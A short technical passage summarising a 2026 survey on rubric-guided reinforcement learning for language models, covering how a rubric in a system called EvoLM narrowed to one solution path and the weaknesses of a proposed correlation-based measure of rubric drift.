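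*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a system called EvoLM, in which a general requirement for mathematical accuracy narrowed to "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The new criterion is easier to check, but a solver who reaches 144 without using the perimeter might fail it.

The survey proposes measuring drift by scoring a fixed set of answers at different times and calculating 1 minus the correlation between the old and new scores. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and it can miss a rubric becoming more generous. If every score rises by one point, the correlation is still perfect, so the measured drift is zero. Developers would also need to compare the average scores. They could also include sound answers that use rare methods in the fixed set and check whether they lose credit after each revision.
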